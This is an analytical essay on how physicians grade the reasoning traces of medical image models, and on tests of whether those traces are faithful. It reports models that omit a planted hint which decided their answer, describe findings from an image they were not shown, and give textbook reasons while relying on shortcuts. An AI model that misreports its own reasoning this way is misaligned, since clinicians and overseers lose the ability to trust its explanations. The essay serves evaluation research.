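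A form could handle this in two stages. The physician first sees the image and the two traces, without their final answers, and chooses the trace that describes the image better. The form then locks that choice, reveals the reference answer and asks for the overall preference. This won't hide the final answers completely, because a trace's last step often reveals its conclusion. But the first choice would at least depend on the physician's own reading of the X-ray, and comparing the two choices would show how often the reference changed her mind.

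Studies should report preference separately for cases in which both models answered correctly, both answered wrongly, and only one was right, whatever the raters see. If DeepMedix-R1 had won 77% of the cases in which both models were right, the physicians would have to have preferred something about the traces themselves. If it had won about half of those cases and nearly all the cases in which only it was right, preference would mostly have been another measure of accuracy.

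## Whether a good trace shows how the model reached its answer

Suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax in a patient who already has a chest drain to treat it. A model has learned from its training images that a chest drain usually goes with a pneumothorax, so it answers "pneumothorax". Its trace lists a thin line along the edge of the lung and the absence of blood vessels beyond it. Both observations are true, and both are textbook signs of a pneumothorax. A physician would grade every step as relevant and correct, and the whole trace as complete. But the model relied on the drain, and would have given the same answer if the line had been invisible. It may well miss a pneumothorax in a patient who has no drain yet and needs one.

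Such a trace is plausible, meaning people find it convincing, but it isn't faithful, because the drain produced the answer. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, distinguish both qualities from correctness. Sceptics argue that physicians can judge only plausibility and correctness. A physician compares the text with the image and with medical knowledge, but neither comparison shows what happened inside the model, even with more raters and clearer definitions.

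Grading could make traces less faithful. The faithful trace in this example would be "There is a chest drain, so there is probably a pneumothorax", and many physicians would mark that down as poor reasoning. If developers trained the model on those marks, it might learn to write the textbook reasons while still relying on the drain. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises a similar worry about training language models on human feedback.

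Researchers sometimes blur the distinction. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness in much the same way, but describes physicians' ratings of qualities such as logical consistency, medical accuracy and completeness as measures of it. By the paper's own definition, those ratings can't measure faithfulness.

To test whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer, researchers have to change the image or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

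### Removing or swapping the image

*Beyond Accuracy* introduces a measure called the hallucinated visual reasoning rate. The researchers gave 400 medical questions to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model DeepMedix-R1 was built from. They asked each question with the right image, with a plain grey image, and with a random image from the same collection. A response counts towards the rate if its trace contains a visual observation that wasn't in the question and the answer stays the same when the random image replaces the right one.

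The rate was 38% of all responses for the original model, 40% for a version trained on text-only medical questions and 43% for a version trained on questions with images. Among responses that contained a visual observation, the answer stayed the same in 53% to 61%. In one example, the researchers asked whether a patient's liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal scan. The text-trained version wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, then described the liver's size and shape as normal.

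A model can use the image and still give the same answer when the image is swapped for another. If the question is whether there is a fracture and neither image shows one, the answer should be "no" both times. On yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, a model that read every image correctly would give the same answer to two random images half the time. If it always described what it saw, its hallucinated visual reasoning rate would be 50%.

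The comparison between versions is more informative, because all three received the same questions and images. After training with images, the share of answers that changed when the image was swapped fell from 48.2% to 39.8%, while accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%. With 400 questions, the rise in accuracy could easily be chance, but the fall in sensitivity to the image is harder to attribute to chance. Because the training rewarded correct answers, the model may have learned to rely more on the wording of the questions.

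A better test is to replace the image with one that makes one of the wrong options correct. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this for 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models relied on learned pairings between images and answers. But the models still switched to the new correct option about half the time, which a model that ignored the image would seldom have done. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

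The researchers also tested models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5's score without images fell to 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so the original options had probably helped it guess. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer, which is what a physician would want.

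Asadi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that reading a trace can't establish how the model reached its answer. They trained a small text-only language model on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On test questions it hadn't seen, it scored higher than every leading vision-language model in the comparison and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The researchers found its explanations comparable to the reference explanations and sometimes indistinguishable from them. None of those explanations could have come from looking at an X-ray, but a physician might have passed many of them because the model had guessed the findings correctly.

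The result shows a weakness in the questions as much as in the models, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. They also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told the image was missing and asked to guess than when asked the question as though the image were there. A developer who checks a test set by asking a model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the image.

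### Changing the trace

Image tests show whether the answer depends on the image, but not whether it depends on the trace. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested this with LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical vision-language models. Each model wrote traces for radiology questions, which were mostly yes-or-no. A language model then changed one clinical detail in each trace, such as a finding's presence, size or side. The researchers had the original model continue from the edited trace as if the text were its own, and counted only edits that should have changed the answer.

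LLaVA-Med's answer matched the one implied by the edited trace in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma's did in 61.6%. Rewording the trace without changing its facts altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. The answers therefore depended at least partly on the facts in the traces.

This result may not extend to longer reasoning, because the traces averaged only 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the whole trace is "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged", editing the trace practically rewrites the answer. Editing a single step in a five-step trace might affect the answer much less.

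The models followed 86.0% and 74.3% of edits about whether something was present, but only 17.2% and 47.4% of edits that switched left and right. The left-right figures come from just 29 and 38 questions, but they suggest that a model can name the wrong side in its trace without this affecting its answer. A physician who marks that step false has therefore found an error, but perhaps not the cause of a wrong answer.

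How researchers present the edited text also affects the result. When Bhowal and colleagues gave LLaVA-Med the same text as outside evidence, it followed only 33.3% of the edits. Researchers who used only this method would have concluded that the trace had little influence.

A trace that drives the answer may still be untrustworthy. The image stayed the same in this experiment, so a model that followed an edit was often following a false statement about an image it could see. A model could invent a finding and reason from it to its answer. The trace would be faithful, but a physician would rightly fail it for correctness.

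Evidence on larger models comes mainly from text-only questions. Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then blanked out the elements that the model's reasoning had cited, one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a sound diagnosis usually rests on several findings and should not change when one is removed.

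Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to the question naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Without hints, they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so the hint must have decided most of these answers. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did in about half the cases. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found a similar omission without adding a hint. On one exam question, a model's explanations seldom mentioned the patient's mental status on arrival, although this had one of the largest effects on its answer.

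A model can answer correctly and still give an unfaithful trace, one that doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which examines language models for clinical decisions, reports that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. A trace that does influence the answer may not improve it. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models were often less accurate on medical image questions when asked to reason step by step than when asked for the answer directly.

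### Comparing the answer with the reasoning

A simpler test is to compare the answer the trace supports with the answer the model gave. If the two differ, the trace as written can't be the reason for the answer. We can conclude much less about how the model reached its answer if they match.

Nam and colleagues asked four small open models to assign BI-RADS categories to 5,106 mammography images from one screening collection. The explanations were largely coherent with the answers, but most often both were wrong, in 56% of MedGemma-4B's responses and 92% of Qwen2-VL-7B's. No model reached the 59.4% accuracy of a program that always chose the most common category.

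A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have produced it. In this study the explanation came last, so the model could have justified whatever answer it had already written. ARIVE writes its trace before its report, so the close match between the two could mean that the trace influenced the report, though the match alone doesn't establish this.

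Nam and colleagues also replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph, a blank image or no image at all. Every question offered "none of the above", which was the correct answer in all three cases.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" with the real mammogram | Without a valid mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63% | 92% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 91% |

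MedGemma-4B assigned a category every time, with an average stated confidence of about 95 out of 100. InternVL3-8B came closest to behaving as it should. Qwen2-VL-7B did just as well in the last column, but it had also rejected most of the real mammograms. Results without an image therefore need to be compared with results on the real images, to tell whether a model detected the missing image or rejects most inputs anyway.

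### Uses that need only a true trace

Defenders of physician grading can accept this and reply that many uses of a trace don't require it to be faithful. If a trace mentions a thin line at the edge of the lung, a clinician can look for it. If the line is there, she has good grounds for the diagnosis, however the model reached it. Physicians often recognise a disease at a glance and put the reasons into words afterwards, and their colleagues can still check those reasons against the image.

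The same holds for training data. Sharma and colleagues found that models trained on their data, which includes radiologists' traces, classified diseases more accurately and tied their statements to the image better. A radiologist's trace used this way needs to be true and instructive, and it involves no model's hidden process. Developers who train on model-written traces can use physicians' labels to remove the false ones.

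Physicians can also find false statements in a trace without knowing whether it is faithful. DeepMedix-R1's description of broken ribs as intact was false whether or not it affected the answer. If a quarter of a model's steps are false, a clinician needs to know that before relying on any of them.

Faithfulness matters more for predicting what a model will do with patients unlike those in the test. High grades on a thousand patients with chest drains are weak evidence of how the model will do on patients without them. If the model relies on the drain, a hospital could find out by testing it on patients without one, but only if someone thought to do so. A faithful trace would have mentioned the drain and given them the idea.

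### Whether traces help clinicians catch errors

The first of these replies assumes that clinicians check what they read, which they don't always do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

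An explanation might make readers more critical or more trusting. Kayser and colleagues studied this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation, a short text, a heat map of the regions that influenced the model, or both. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was.

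Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When wrong advice came with a mostly true text, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. Participants also liked the text explanations best.

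True statements helped participants when the advice was right but misled them when the advice was wrong, which complicates the argument for grading correctness. Making a model's observations more accurate without improving its conclusions could make its wrong answers harder to reject.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help, with GPT-4's diagnosis alone, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

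Part of that advantage may come from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But the advantage wasn't significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, which left less data.

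Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for those who saw the diagnosis alone, depending on whether the brief text with it was correct. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by leading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses more often. GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the cases with reasoning, and its reasoning was flawed in all four, so the experiment didn't include the mostly true explanations of wrong answers that misled participants in Kayser and colleagues' study.

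The models in both experiments are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes but also write more fluently, and it is unclear which change matters more to a busy reader. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians were more willing to rely on a system whose reasoning they could see, and especially valued traces in which it identified and corrected a contradiction. Greater trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable, and a visible correction may not have affected the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which wasn't specific to clinicians, found that people who agreed with a model's answer examined its reasoning less, and that omissions were the hardest errors to spot. It is therefore useful for physicians to grade completeness in advance, because later readers are unlikely to notice what is missing.

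### Which tests to add to physicians' grades

Each criterion supports a limited claim, and a stronger claim needs a further test.

| High score on | What it supports | Test for a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The steps are about the question | Edit a step and see whether the answer follows |
| Correctness | The statements are usually true | Grade traces written from the wrong image |
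| Completeness | The trace covers what a reader needs | Give the trace without the image to another physician and see which answer she reaches |
| Grounded preference | Physicians find the descriptions better | Swap the image and see whether the descriptions and boxes change |
| Overall preference | Physicians think this model's reasoning is better | Measure physicians' decisions with and without the trace |

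The wrong-image test is the easiest to add to an existing study. The model receives a question about one patient with another patient's X-ray, and writes a trace. A physician then grades the trace against the first patient's X-ray, without knowing which traces came from the wrong image. Suppose physicians pass 75% of steps when the model saw the right image and 65% when it saw the wrong one. Seeing the right image would then add only ten percentage points, and most of the correctness score would come from statements that fit many patients, such as "there are no fractures".

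The two patients should have different correct answers, or the same trace could be right for both. Their X-rays should also be similar in view and in any tubes or lines, so the mismatch isn't obvious. If physicians pass nearly as many steps when the trace and X-ray don't match as when they do, they may not be looking at the X-rays closely. Researchers could check this by including a few deliberately false steps.

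Researchers could also use physicians' labels to edit traces, replacing a step that physicians marked false with a true statement and letting the model continue from there. If a wrong answer becomes right, the false step probably contributed to the mistake. If the answer stays the same, the cause may lie elsewhere. This test requires editing the model's output partway through, which many commercial systems don't allow.

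Researchers can run a hint test on any model. Requests for X-rays often include a suspected diagnosis, so researchers could add a wrong one and record whether the answer changes and whether the trace mentions the suggestion. If the suggestion changes the answer and the trace omits it, the trace is unfaithful in a way that matters in practice. Passing the test is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the test covers only the influence that the researchers thought to add.

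To claim that traces make clinicians safer, researchers need an experiment like Spitzer and colleagues' but with many more wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers should come with traces that physicians have graded as mostly correct, and one group of clinicians should see the same answers without traces. The researchers should report separately how often clinicians accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones, because a trace that only increases trust will raise the first rate and lower the second.
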